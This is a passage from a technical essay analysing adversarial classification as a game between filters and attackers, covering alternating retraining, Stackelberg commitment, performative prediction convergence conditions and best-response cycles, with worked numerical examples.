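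Liu and Chawla call a one-shot solution of this problem unrealistic, because spammers and filters react to each other repeatedly and don't settle everything in a single exchange. Their Algorithm 1 therefore goes through the exchange step by step:

1. Train $w$ on the unaltered data and set the attacker's payoff to zero.
2. Hold $w$ fixed and find the shift $a$ that maximises the objective.
3. Apply the shift to the spam, hold the data fixed, and retrain $w$.
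4. Compare the attacker's payoff with its previous value. If it has risen, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.
5. Return the classifier, together with the sum of the attacker's shifts.

*Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries* (Chivukula, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from Liu's group, mentions that such a game can also end when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

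Although the attacker moves first in every round, it doesn't lead in the game-theoretic sense. A leader would judge each possible shift by its payoff after the learner has retrained, as in the max-min formula. In step 2, the attacker instead treats the current classifier as fixed. This makes no difference to the solution if the objective has a saddle point, but otherwise the formula and the algorithm define different problems. In the two-by-two game, for example, the attacker gets 3 by committing and 2 by alternating.

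The group's later papers continue to combine the two ideas. *An efficient adversarial learning strategy for constructing robust classification boundaries* (Liu, Chawla and colleagues, 2012) describes the earlier research as modelling a sequential Stackelberg game and solving for "its Nash equilibrium".

### The runs

On two-dimensional synthetic data, the program stopped after 8 iterations, as the attacker's payoff rose from 0 to 0.2696. It needed 19 iterations on a collection of real spam and fewer than 50 on pairs of handwritten digits, where the attacker tries to get one digit classified as the other. Each iteration takes two optimisations, one for each player, so the method is computationally practical for linear classifiers.

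Liu and Chawla then tested the resulting spam filter month by month against a plain support vector machine and plain logistic regression. They concluded that the equilibrium classifier's error rates held up better as the data changed. A Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each test set and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance, gave p = 0.0044, which is good evidence that the methods don't all perform alike. Identifying which pairs of methods differ takes a further test. The Friedman test also assumes independent trials, and successive months of one mail collection are not independent.

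More importantly, neither competing method accounted for the attacker. Liu and Chawla didn't solve the same objective in one shot and compare the two filters, so their results can't show that playing in rounds is better than solving the game directly. Any benefit could come from training on shifted spam, which a one-shot method also does. Brückner and Scheffer's email test a year later doesn't answer the question either, because it included no alternating method.

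The argument about realism is also weaker than it appears, because Liu and Chawla's program simulates the whole exchange. The developer still has to supply the attacker's payoff, including the penalty $\rho_A$, and playing more rounds won't correct a wrong value.

### A peak in payoff is not an equilibrium

The attacker's payoff stops rising at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player wants to move, but it can also stop rising before the players reach one. The algorithm's assumption that a payoff that has stopped rising indicates equilibrium is therefore false. In each round, the attacker's move in step 2 raises the payoff and the retraining in step 3 lowers it. The net change over a round need not stay positive until play settles, so the payoff can peak and then fall while both players are still moving.

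The synthetic run shows signs of this. In its last step, the second coordinate of the attacker's shift went from −2.206 to −2.428, a change of about 10%. An attacker at a fixed point would have repeated its previous move, apart from rounding. The pair may still have been close to an equilibrium, but the payoff alone is not enough to determine how close.

Stopping at the first round without a gain would also hide a cycle. In the repeated spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, play alternated between two states indefinitely. A program using this rule would stop early and return one of the two states as its solution.

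A proper check takes little extra work. The program can compute the attacker's best response to the final classifier and the learner's best response to the final data, then measure how much either player would gain by switching. Brückner and colleagues' first method for finding Nash equilibria already computes this quantity.

Another problem with the printed algorithm is that it adds up the attacker's moves from all the rounds. In the synthetic run, this would give about 10.7 in the first coordinate, but the table of results shows 1.41. Each move in the table is probably already the total shift from the original data, so adding the moves counts the same displacement repeatedly. A programmer who followed the printed version would shift the spam more than seven times too far in that coordinate.

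The choice between the two readings affects a program's results because the penalty is quadratic. Suppose $\rho_A=1$ and the attacker moves 8 units from the original data in eight steps of 1. If the penalty applies to the total distance, it is $\frac12\cdot 8^2=32$. If it applies to each step separately, the penalties add up to only 4. An attacker penalized by the step can therefore move much further for the same total penalty, and the learner would prepare for attacks that no spammer would find worthwhile.

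### When the attacker's own problem has several peaks

Step 2 assumes the program can find the attacker's best response. The learner's problem in step 3 is convex and therefore easy to solve. The attacker's problem is harder because the attacker maximises a convex loss minus a convex penalty, and this difference can have several local maxima.

Take one spam message with a single feature $x=2/3$, a filter with weight $w=3$, the hinge loss and $\rho_A=1$. The message scores 2, which is safely on the spam side, and the learner's loss is zero. If the attacker shifts the feature by $a$, the part of the objective that depends on $a$ is

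$$-\tfrac12a^2+\max\big(0,\;1-3(\tfrac23+a)\big).$$

The attacker's payoff is 0 at $a=0$. Small shifts in either direction lower it, since the hinge loss stays at zero until $a$ falls below $-1/3$, where the payoff is about −0.06. As $a$ decreases further, the loss grows faster than the penalty, and the payoff rises to 3.5 at $a=-3$. Both $a=0$ and $a=-3$ are therefore local maxima, but $a=-3$ is far better for the attacker.

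A solver that starts at $a=0$ and moves only uphill will stay there, even though shifting to $a=-3$ would lower the message's score from 2 to −7. The attacker's payoff then doesn't rise in the first round, so the algorithm stops and returns the learner's original filter, wrongly indicating that no attack on it would benefit the attacker.

The difficulty disappears if the penalty curves more strongly than the loss. With logistic loss, the curvature of the loss in $a$ is at most $\|w\|^2/4$, so the attacker's problem has a single peak whenever $\|w\|^2\le4\rho_A$. A learner can meet this condition by keeping its weights small, but they must be smaller when the attacker's penalty for changing its data is lower. The hinge loss has no such bound on its curvature because its slope jumps at the corner.

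A search that doesn't depend on the local slope is less likely to get stuck. In their 2009 paper, Liu and Chawla used a genetic algorithm to look for the attacker's move. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate attacks, favours those with the highest payoffs, and makes new candidates by combining and randomly altering the survivors. It can jump from one peak to another, but it isn't guaranteed to find the highest one.

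Liu's group later applied the idea to neural networks. In *Adversarial learning games with deep learning models*, the attacker's moves are genetic operations, and the tests use the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. *Adversarial deep learning models with multiple adversaries* extends this to several attackers. Each plays a separate two-player game against the network, and the learner then retrains on all the manipulated images the games produce.

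Chivukula and colleagues replaced the genetic search with a form of simulated annealing, which tries random steps and sometimes accepts one that lowers the payoff. A second neural network compresses each image into a code, which the attacker alters and the network can then turn back into an image. The attacker's payoff is the classifier's error minus a multiple of the size of the change. After each attack, the classifier retrains on both the original and manipulated images.

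The stopping rule is again a weak point, because the text and the printed algorithm disagree. In the text, the game ends when the attacker's payoff starts to fall, and the authors call this point a Nash equilibrium. The printed algorithm exits only in a round in which the payoff has risen and the error exceeds a preset threshold of 15. It therefore stops as soon as an attack succeeds well enough, when the attacker is still gaining and the classifier has yet to respond.

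In the MNIST experiments, the attacker disguised each of seven digits as an 8. The ordinary network's error, measured as one minus the F-measure, was between 1.1% and 4.9% on unaltered test images and between 8.8% and 54.7% on manipulated ones. Retraining on the attacker's manipulations brought the error to between 3.6% and 6.4%. Networks trained on images from other attack methods did much worse on the same test, but the comparison favors the retrained network because only it had seen manipulations from the attacker that supplied the test images. The attacker also didn't get to respond after the retraining. The experiment shows that training on an attack helps against that attack, which is much weaker than equilibrium.

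### An attacker that really leads

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, also make the attacker the leader, and they compute its commitment accordingly. Let $T$ be a transformation of the bad objects, such as spam or fraudulent loan applications, and let $h_T$ be the learner's best classifier once it has seen $T$. They rate each transformation by the profit it earns against $h_T$:

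$$W(T)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{profit from transformed bad objects that } h_T \text{ lets through}\big].$$

The attacker chooses the $T$ with the largest $W(T)$. Each player knows the other's payoff function, so this is a one-shot computation even though the players move in turn. To evaluate a single $T$, the program has to retrain the classifier on transformed data, draw a sample of bad objects, and average the profits of those that pass. It searches over transformations with simulated annealing. For problems with one attribute, the authors preferred an exhaustive search on a fine grid, because annealing took too much computing time.

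They use the result to predict how well a classifier will work in the long run, before anyone invests in deploying it, rather than to train a better filter directly. In one set of simulations, the classifier initially misclassified only 0.22% of objects. When the attacker faced little or no penalty for transforming its objects, even the best retrained classifier let a significant share of them through. Raising the attacker's penalty for each unit of change to 0.2 brought its equilibrium gain close to zero, and further increases had little effect on that gain. Raising the learner's penalty for false alarms increased both the attacker's gain and the error rate, because the learner then had to let more doubtful objects pass.

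Kantarcioglu and Xi give an example in *Adversarial Data Mining* with three attributes, only one of which the learner can monitor. Legitimate objects have an average value of 1 on each attribute, and attack objects average 3, 3.5 and 4, all with variance 1. The two classes are equally common, and the attacker can multiply the attack objects' values by any constant. The error rates before the attack, in the third column, follow from the distance between the classes.

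| Attribute | Attacker's penalty per unit of change | Error before the attack | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Second | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| Third | 0 | 7% | 23% |

A learner that looked only at past data would choose the third attribute, which is the worst once the attacker adapts. The second is best in the long run, although it has neither the heaviest penalty nor the lowest initial error. Equilibrium computation is useful in practice for finding the best long-run attribute, and the stopping point of an alternating algorithm can't reliably replace it.

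Kantarcioglu and Xi also write that at such an equilibrium "obviously neither player has the incentive to change its action". This is generally untrue for the attacker. In the two-by-two game, for example, a leading attacker would gain by breaking its commitment.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues introduce their model with malware that sends spam from infected computers, and a few invented numbers for that case show the problem. The malware can send 100, 50 or 10 emails a day and earns one unit per email unless the learner detects it. The learner can do without an alarm, flag machines that send more than 50 emails, or flag those that send more than 10. Missed spam costs the learner a tenth of a unit per email. False alarms cost it 2 with the higher threshold and 12 with the lower one. Its total losses are:

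| Malware sends | No alarm | Alarm above 50 | Alarm above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 emails** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **50 emails** | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| **10 emails** | 1 | 3 | 13 |

If the attacker sends 100 emails, the learner sets the alarm above 50 and the attacker earns nothing. If the attacker sends 50, catching it would do the learner more harm than good, so the learner switches off the alarm and the attacker earns 50. An attacker that moves first therefore sends 50. But once the learner has switched off the alarm, the attacker would rather send 100.

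Alternating best responses never converge in this game. Without an alarm, the attacker sends 100. The learner sets the alarm above 50, the attacker drops to 50, the learner switches the alarm off, and the cycle starts again. Applying Liu and Chawla's rule to the payoff at each of the attacker's moves would incorrectly identify an equilibrium when the payoff fell from 100 to 50, although the game has none without randomisation.

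Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues say in their account of the malware that play can settle because lowering the threshold further would flag too many legitimate machines. They don't mention that the learner might raise the threshold when the alarm no longer catches anyone.

### Who moves first

Liu and Chawla hold that the attacker always moves first. This view has some merit, because a filter can only learn from spam that somebody has already sent. Brückner and Scheffer object to both Liu and Chawla's 2009 paper and the model of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues because an attacker who moves first reveals its change in advance.

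Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They say the learner "sets the tone" by choosing its attributes and a type of classifier before the game begins. The attacker then transforms its data, and the learner adjusts the classifier's parameters. They keep the type of classifier fixed during the game because retuning a model costs much less than developing a new one. Their game therefore covers only the last two of the three moves. In Brückner and Scheffer's game, the learner fixes its parameters first and the attacker responds to them. Both orders occur in the endless cycle of retraining and evasion, so the dispute is about which move to treat as the first.

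It is reasonable to treat the player whose move takes longer to revise as the leader, since the player who can respond quickly will act as the follower. If an email provider retrains its filter within minutes of each new spam campaign, while spammers need weeks to develop one, the attacker effectively commits first. If the provider releases a filter once a month and spammers can test messages against it every hour, the provider, as the learner, effectively commits first. Chivukula and colleagues remark that attackers can generate evasions faster and more cheaply than a learner can retrain. If so, the learner should lead, but their model makes the attacker the leader.

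The choice affects how well a learner should expect to do. In a zero-sum game,

$$\max_a\min_w L(w,a)\;\le\;\min_w\max_a L(w,a),$$

so a learner never loses more when the attacker has to move first, and may lose less. A developer who assumes a leading attacker when spammers in fact see the filter first will underestimate the filter's losses. The malware game isn't zero-sum, but the order has a similar effect there. If the attacker has to commit, it sends 50 emails and the learner loses 5. If the learner has to commit, its best choice is the alarm above 50. The attacker again sends 50, and the learner loses 7.

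In that second solution the learner loses 2 on an alarm that never catches the malware. This is worthwhile because without the alarm the attacker would send 100 emails and the learner would lose 10. Kantarcioglu and Xi mention a generalisation of their model in which the learner may punish the attacker, at a loss to itself, instead of choosing its best reply. Such a threat works only if the attacker knows of it and believes it before choosing its transformation, and a learner that can make one has in effect become the leader.

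## When alternating best responses converge, cycle or diverge

Alternating play settled in Liu and Chawla's two-by-two game and went round forever in the malware game. The reason is easier to see if we treat a whole round as one step. Let $a(w)$ be the attacker's best response to the model $w$, and let

$$G(w)=\arg\min_{w'}L(w',a(w))$$

be the learner's best response to that. A learner that starts at $w_0$ goes on to play $G(w_0)$, then $G(G(w_0))$, and so on, and a stable point is a model with $G(w)=w$. What happens in the long run depends largely on whether $G$ brings two different models closer together or pushes them further apart.

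### The contraction condition

Suppose there is a number $k<1$ such that

$$\|G(w)-G(w')\|\le k\,\|w-w'\|$$

for every two models $w$ and $w'$. Mathematicians call such a $G$ a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one stable point, and play approaches it from any starting model, with the remaining distance shrinking at least by the factor $k$ in each round. There can't be two stable points, because $G$ would have to leave both where they are and also move them closer together.

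*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out when retraining is a contraction. It calls a prediction performative if it changes the data it is about, as when a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. Altering one's data to get past a classifier is a special case.

The condition uses three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model moves by one unit. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the learner's loss changes when the data move by one unit. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least rate at which that slope rises as the model changes. With a single weight the argument is short. Two models that differ by $\Delta$ provoke data that differ by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$. This changes the slope of the learner's loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta$,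 and since the slope rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit of $w$, the minimum moves by at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta/\gamma$. Retraining is therefore a contraction whenever

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}<1.$$

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the condition cannot be weakened in general, because for every value of $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ from 1 upwards there is some problem on which retraining fails to converge. Strong convexity is essential too. Suppose the model is a number $w$ between −1 and 1, the learner's loss is $wy$, and the data respond with $y=\varepsilon w$. If $w$ is positive, $y$ is positive and the learner's best response is −1. That makes $y$ negative, so the next best response is 1. Play alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is, even though $w=0$ is a stable point. An ordinary training problem can have a solution without strong convexity,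 so the requirement arises only because the data respond to the model.

With real data, the learner sees only a sample each round. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on samples still gets close to the stable point if $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below one half, but the sample size their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of features.

$G$ may shrink distances near a stable point but stretch them farther away, so there is also a local version of the condition. With one weight, play that starts close enough to a stable point $w^*$ converges to it if $|G'(w^*)|<1$ and moves away if $|G'(w^*)|>1$. With several weights, the derivative is a matrix, and its spectral radius (the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue) has to be below 1. *Linearly Coupled Communication Games* (2009) applies this test to users of a shared communication system. *Existence and Uniqueness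 Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) interprets a similar condition as a limit on strategic feedback. A change in one player's move changes the others' moves, which in turn affect the first player, and these effects die out if the feedback is below 1.

The spectral radius can be below 1 even if a single round increases the distance. Take a map with derivative

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&4\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

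whose eigenvalues are both 0.5. A model that is off by (0, 1) is off by (4, 0.5) after one round, then by (4, 0.25), (3, 0.125) and (2, 0.0625). Someone who watched only the first two rounds would probably conclude that play was diverging.

### A quadratic game

The simplest game with all three kinds of behaviour has one number on each side. Let $w$ be the weight a filter gives to some clue, and $a$ the effort a spammer puts into disguising it. The learner minimises

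$$\tfrac12pw^2-cw+bwa$$

and the attacker minimises

$$\tfrac12qa^2-bwa.$$

The clue is worth $c$ per unit of weight, $p$ and $q$ set the players' penalties for large moves, and $b$ measures how strongly the disguise affects the filter. Setting the attacker's derivative to zero gives $a=bw/q$, and setting the learner's to zero gives $w=(c-ba)/p$. Together they give

$$w_{t+1}=\frac{c-(b^2/q)\,w_t}{p}.$$

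The stable point is $w^*=cq/(pq+b^2)$, and subtracting it from both sides leaves

$$w_{t+1}-w^*=-\frac{b^2}{pq}\,(w_t-w^*).$$

So play that starts away from the stable point converges exactly when $b^2<pq$. Because of the minus sign, the learner overshoots $w^*$ in every round. With $p=q=c=1$ and a start at $w=1$, play produces the following models.

| $b$ | Factor $b^2/(pq)$ | Equilibrium $w^*$ | Successive models |
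|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1, 0.75, 0.8125, 0.797, 0.801, … |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 1, −3, 13, −51, 205, … |

All three games have exactly one equilibrium, and anyone who knows the payoffs can find it by solving two linear equations. The uniqueness test that Brückner and colleagues used for one-shot games confirms this. The matrix of derivatives is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}p&b\\-b&q\end{pmatrix},$$

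and for any vector $v=(v_1,v_2)$ we get $v\cdot Mv=pv_1^2+qv_2^2$. The coupling $b$ cancels, so the equilibrium stays unique however strongly the players affect each other. Convergence is a different matter, because $b$ enters it squared. A unique equilibrium therefore tells us nothing about whether alternating play will find it. (The equilibrium is also not the learner's best commitment unless $b=0$.)

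In live play these differences raise the learner's loss. At $b=1$ its loss after the attacker's reply alternates between 0.5 and 0, while at the equilibrium it would be −0.125. At $b=2$ the loss grows from 3.5 to 43.5 and then to 747.5. A real filter has limits on its weights, which turn divergence into a cycle. If $w$ has to stay between −10 and 10, it ends up jumping between those two limits in the $b=2$ game.

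Near the threshold, convergence can be too slow to be useful. With $b=0.5$, the error falls below 1% of its initial size in four rounds. With $b^2=0.99$, this takes 459 rounds, or about 38 years for a provider that retrains monthly.

The general condition reproduces the factor $b^2/(pq)$ if $\beta$ measures only how fast the slope of the learner's cost changes with the data. Here the data are the attacker's $a$, which moves by $b/q$ per unit of $w$. The slope changes by $b$ per unit of $a$, and the strong convexity is $p$. Perdomo and colleagues define $\beta$ so that it also limits how fast the slope changes with the model, which can make their condition stricter than necessary. For $p=4$, $b=1$ and $q=0.5$, play converges with a factor of 0.5, but their $\beta$ is 4 and the condition fails. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) uses only the part of $\beta$ that concerns the data,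 which gives the exact factor here.

The same paper deals with the realistic case where only a share $1-\alpha$ of the data reacts to the model, which multiplies the factor by $1-\alpha$. In the game with $b=2$, if only a fifth of the spam comes from people who adapt to the filter, the factor drops from 4 to 0.8 and play converges to about 0.56. The rest of the data may still change for other reasons, in which case the stable point moves and the learner has to follow it.

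A learner can also force convergence by penalising its own weights more heavily. In the game with $b=2$, raising $p$ from 1 to 8 lowers the factor to 0.5, but it also creates a different game, whose equilibrium is 0.083 instead of 0.2. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that such added regularisation can remove the equilibria that mattered.

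### Finding a stable point that retraining misses

When retraining diverges, the equilibrium may also be hard to compute by other methods. In the quadratic game, solving the equations is enough to find it. But Anagnostides and colleagues prove that in general, once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1, finding even an approximate stable point is PPAD-hard. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient method. The result holds even when the learner's loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model. They also show that any algorithm that learns about the problem only by retraining needs exponentially many retrainings in the worst case, however it chooses the models to try.

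The difficulty comes partly from bounds on the weights. Without bounds, a linear response and a quadratic loss lead to a system of linear equations, which is easy to solve. In the hard examples, every weight has to lie between 0 and 1, and an algorithm has to work out which weights are 0, which are 1, and which are in between. With $d$ weights, there are $3^d$ combinations to consider.

The direction of the feedback also matters. In the quadratic game, the attacker's response always pushes the learner back against its previous move. The many-weight version, with a coupling $w\cdot Ba$ for some matrix $B$, has the same property, and its derivative matrix still passes the test above for every $B$. Efficient methods such as extragradient descent then find the equilibrium, even with limits on the weights. The hard examples lack this structure because the data may respond in any direction. So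 the hardness result concerns unrestricted feedback, and the equilibrium can be fairly easy to find when the attacker gains exactly what the learner loses.

### Applicants who adjust their credit data

Perdomo and colleagues also ran the process on a credit-scoring data set with 18,357 people and 10 features. A logistic regression predicts who will default. Applicants can change how much of their available credit they use, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real-estate loans. They want a low predicted risk but incur a quadratic penalty for changes, so each shifts these three features from $x$ to $x-\varepsilon\theta$, where $\theta$ holds the classifier's weights and $\varepsilon$ is larger when the penalty is smaller.

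Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of $\varepsilon$ and diverged for large ones. In a version with only two features, the models oscillated when $\varepsilon$ was large. These results roughly match the theory, which guarantees convergence when $\varepsilon$ is below $\gamma/\beta$. Perdomo and colleagues report that only the run with $\varepsilon=0.01$ met this condition. Their settings make $\gamma$ about 0.054 and $\beta$ at least 2, so the threshold is at most 0.027, but retraining also converged for some larger values of $\varepsilon$.

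A guarantee that covers every problem with given $\beta$ and $\gamma$ will be pessimistic about most of them, so a provider who can't verify the condition shouldn't conclude that retraining will fail. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, correctly says that the guarantee is lost if an assumption does not hold. The experiment is also only partly realistic, because the people are real but their reactions follow the formula $x-\varepsilon\theta$, which is smooth and the same for everyone.

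### Cycles with no equilibrium to find

Best responses to a filter are often discontinuous. A spammer leaves a message alone until rewriting it becomes worthwhile, and then changes a lot at once. If $G$ is discontinuous, there may be no stable point for play to converge to.

Matching pennies is the standard example. The earlier game, in which the filter can scan either the text or the images of a message, becomes matching pennies if an advertisement is worth the same to the spammer in either place.

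| | Advertisement is in | Filter scans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | text | text | blocked |
| **Attacker moves** | image | text | gets through |
| **Learner moves** | image | images | blocked |
| **Attacker moves** | text | images | gets through |
| **Learner moves** | text | text | blocked |

After four moves, play has gone through all four possible states without reaching an equilibrium and is back where it began. In the one-shot solution, both players choose at random with equal probability. Alternating best responses can't stay at that solution even if they start there. When the filter scans text half the time, the spammer does equally well with text and images, and whichever one the program picks as the best response restarts the cycle.

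Perdomo and colleagues give a version with a continuous model. The learner predicts a number between 0 and 1 with squared loss, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Retraining gives 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and every prediction is as wrong as possible. The best commitment is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such jumps in the outcome are common wherever somebody acts on a cutoff. For example, public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some threshold, and in data from Wisconsin, graduation rates change suddenly at that point. Farina and Perdomo address the problem by letting the learner randomise over several models.

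How common are cycles? In a game with finitely many moves and no ties, every move has exactly one best response, so play must sooner or later return to an earlier state and repeat itself from there. The only question is whether it ends in an equilibrium or in a longer loop. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, study this for games with $n$ moves a side and random payoffs. For zero-sum games the expected number of equilibria without randomisation is

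$$\frac{(n!)^2}{(2n-1)!}.$$

A zero-sum game without ties can't have two such equilibria, so this is also the probability that one exists. It is 2/3 for two moves a side, 0.3 for three, and about 1 in 9,200 for ten. In nearly all large zero-sum games, alternating best responses therefore cycle from every starting point, and the length of the longest loop grows roughly with the square root of $n$. When both players have the same payoffs, play always settles at an equilibrium. When their payoffs are unrelated, the chance that a large game has no equilibrium is about 37%. Karelas and colleagues cite a result by Heinrich and colleagues that in large games, players who move in a fixed order rarely reach an equilibrium even when one exists.

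These figures don't estimate how often real filters cycle. When payoffs are random, those of two nearly identical attacks differ as much as those of any other two, whereas in practice a spammer who changes one more word gets almost the same result. Comparing the classes is still informative, because they differ only in how the players' interests relate.

Cycles can also persist under small disturbances. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) shows that a cycle is stable under best-response dynamics if no profitable deviation leads out of it. Lloyd Shapley had already shown in 1964 that play can fail to reach an equilibrium even if each player best-responds to the opponent's whole history and not just to the last move.

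### Retraining that runs away

In the quadratic game, the learner overshoots in alternating directions. Retraining can also go wrong by moving steadily in one direction, and the one-point squared-loss game from the discussion of one-shot methods is an example. There $x=y=1$, and the attacker, who wants a prediction of 0, answers a model $w$ with $x'=\kappa/(\kappa+w^2)$, where $\kappa$ is the price of changing the data. A learner that retrains on this point alone fits it exactly by choosing $w=1/x'$, so

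$$w_{t+1}=1+\frac{w_t^2}{\kappa}.$$

For $\kappa=2$, starting from the model that ignores the attacker, play goes as follows.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model $w$** | 1 | 1.5 | 2.125 | 3.26 | 6.31 |
| **Loss after the attacker's reply** | 0.111 | 0.087 | 0.121 | 0.234 | 0.487 |

The first retraining helps because it happens to land near the best commitment, $w=\sqrt2$, where the loss is 0.086. Every later round makes the filter worse, and the loss approaches 1. The attacker responds to each larger weight by shrinking $x$ further, and the learner then needs an even larger weight to fit the resulting data.

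The learner cannot detect this from its training results. Its loss is zero immediately after each retraining, since one weight can always fit one point, and rises only once the attacker has replied. A provider that judged its filter by how well it fits the latest spam would see perfect scores throughout the escalation.

A stable point has to satisfy $w^2-\kappa w+\kappa=0$, which has real solutions only if $\kappa\ge4$. For $\kappa=6.25$ the solutions are 1.25 and 5. The derivative of the map, $2w/\kappa$, is 0.4 at 1.25 and 1.6 at 5, so 1.25 attracts nearby models and 5 repels them. Starting from 1, the models go 1, 1.16, 1.215, 1.236, 1.245 and approach 1.25. Any start between −5 and 5 converges to 1.25, while a start above 5 diverges as before. The map isn't a contraction over all models, so Banach's theorem doesn't apply, but the local condition correctly identifies the point where play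 settles.

At $w=1.25$ the prediction is exactly 1 even after the attacker's reply, so the loss is zero and $w=1.25$ also solves the one-shot problem. So does $w=5$, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there or at $-5$. Stable points solve the one-shot problem here only because there is a single data point. Being stable then means fitting that point perfectly after the attack, which gives the lowest possible loss.

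*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* introduces the general squared-loss game by describing this same process, in which the learner trains on the modified data and the interaction continues until the two sides reach an equilibrium. With $\kappa=2$, they would never reach one. The paper then solves a bilevel program for the best commitment, which exists in this example whether or not retraining converges.

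### Games in which play always settles

Alternating best responses reach an equilibrium in several classes of games, including potential games (Monderer and Shapley, 1996) and supermodular games (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990). Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) list the main classes in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, but note that the proofs rely on specific properties of those games and may not carry over to a classifier and its attacker. They then prove that retraining can fail to converge even for a linear classifier.

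A potential game has a single function $\Phi(w,a)$ that changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost whenever that player alone changes its move. Each best response that lowers a player's cost therefore lowers $\Phi$ too. In a finite game $\Phi$ can't keep falling, so play eventually reaches an equilibrium, where neither player can improve. The simplest case is a game with identical payoffs, where $\Phi$ is the common cost.

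Matching pennies can't be a potential game. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, each of the four moves in the cycle gains the mover 2, so $\Phi$ would have to fall by 8 on a path that returns to its starting point. For smooth costs there is a general test: a potential exists only if

$$\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial w\,\partial a}=\frac{\partial^2A}{\partial w\,\partial a}.$$

In the quadratic game the two sides are $b$ and $-b$. In any zero-sum game $A=-L$, so the two sides are equal only if both are zero, which means that neither player's move affects what the other should do. A zero-sum game in which the attack affects the learner's best choice is therefore never a potential game. Adding penalties that depend only on a player's own move doesn't make it one, because they drop out of the test.

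In supermodular games, by contrast, a higher move by one player makes the other want to move higher. If play starts at the lowest moves, it can only climb, and since the moves have an upper limit, it has to converge. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* credits early convergence results of this sort to Topkis (1979) and Vives (1990) but notes that they did not hold universally. Kandori and Rob (1995) proved that every path of best responses converges in finite, symmetric, strictly supermodular games.

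In the quadratic game, the spammer puts in more effort when the filter relies more on the clue, but the filter relies less on the clue when the spammer puts in more effort. Measuring effort on a reversed scale only swaps which response rises and which falls. In every smooth zero-sum game with strongly convex costs, one response likewise rises and the other falls, because the cross-derivatives of the two players' costs have opposite signs.

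Adversarial games that are far from zero-sum can be exceptions, as Liu and Chawla's two-by-two game is. The one-point squared-loss game has the supermodular pattern, because a larger weight makes the attacker shrink the data more, and smaller data raise the learner's best weight. If the learner's weight is capped at 10, play that starts at $w=1$ therefore converges for every $\kappa$. For $\kappa=2$ the weight climbs to 10 and stays there, which is a Nash equilibrium of the capped game. The learner's loss there is 0.65, compared with 0.111 for the model trained as if there were no attacker.

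## How far a settled retraining process is from the best commitment

Alternating best responses can only settle at a Nash equilibrium, because play stops when neither side gains by changing its move. The learner's loss there may be higher than if it had committed to a different model. In the quadratic spam game with $p=q=c=1$ and $b=0.5$, retraining converges to a weight of $w=0.8$.

### What the learner pays for ignoring the reply

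The spammer in this game answers a weight $w$ with effort $a=0.5w$. Putting that into the learner's cost gives what each weight costs once the spammer has replied:

$$\tfrac12w^2-w+0.5\,w\cdot0.5\,w=0.75w^2-w.$$

This is lowest at $w=2/3$, where it equals −0.333. At the stable point it is −0.320. (A learner that ignores the clue altogether pays 0, so a negative cost is a saving.)

Suppose the learner starts at the best commitment, a weight of 2/3, and then retrains. The best weight against the spammer's current effort of 1/3 is 0.833, which would lower the cost from −0.333 to −0.347 if that effort stayed the same. But the spammer responds by raising its effort to 0.417, and the cost rises to −0.3125, worse than before retraining. Later rounds bring it to −0.320. A leader keeps the weight at 2/3 because a filter that relies less on the clue gives the spammer less reason to disguise it.

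The result is different again if the spammer has to commit first, knowing that the more the spammer disguises the clue, the less the learner will rely on it.

| | Weight $w$ | Effort $a$ | Learner's cost | Spammer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retraining settles** | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.320 | −0.080 |
| **Learner commits first** | 0.667 | 0.333 | −0.333 | −0.056 |
| **Spammer commits first** | 0.833 | 0.333 | −0.347 | −0.083 |

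Both players do better when the spammer commits first than when retraining settles, and the learner even does better as a follower than as a leader. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) reports that both players can prefer this reversed order in standard learning settings. It also shows that a learner that can choose how often it updates can steer play to the Stackelberg equilibrium with either player as leader, because the player that adapts more slowly becomes the leader. This works only if the slower player judges its moves by their results after the other player has responded. If each player just responds to the other's last move, they still end up at 0.8.

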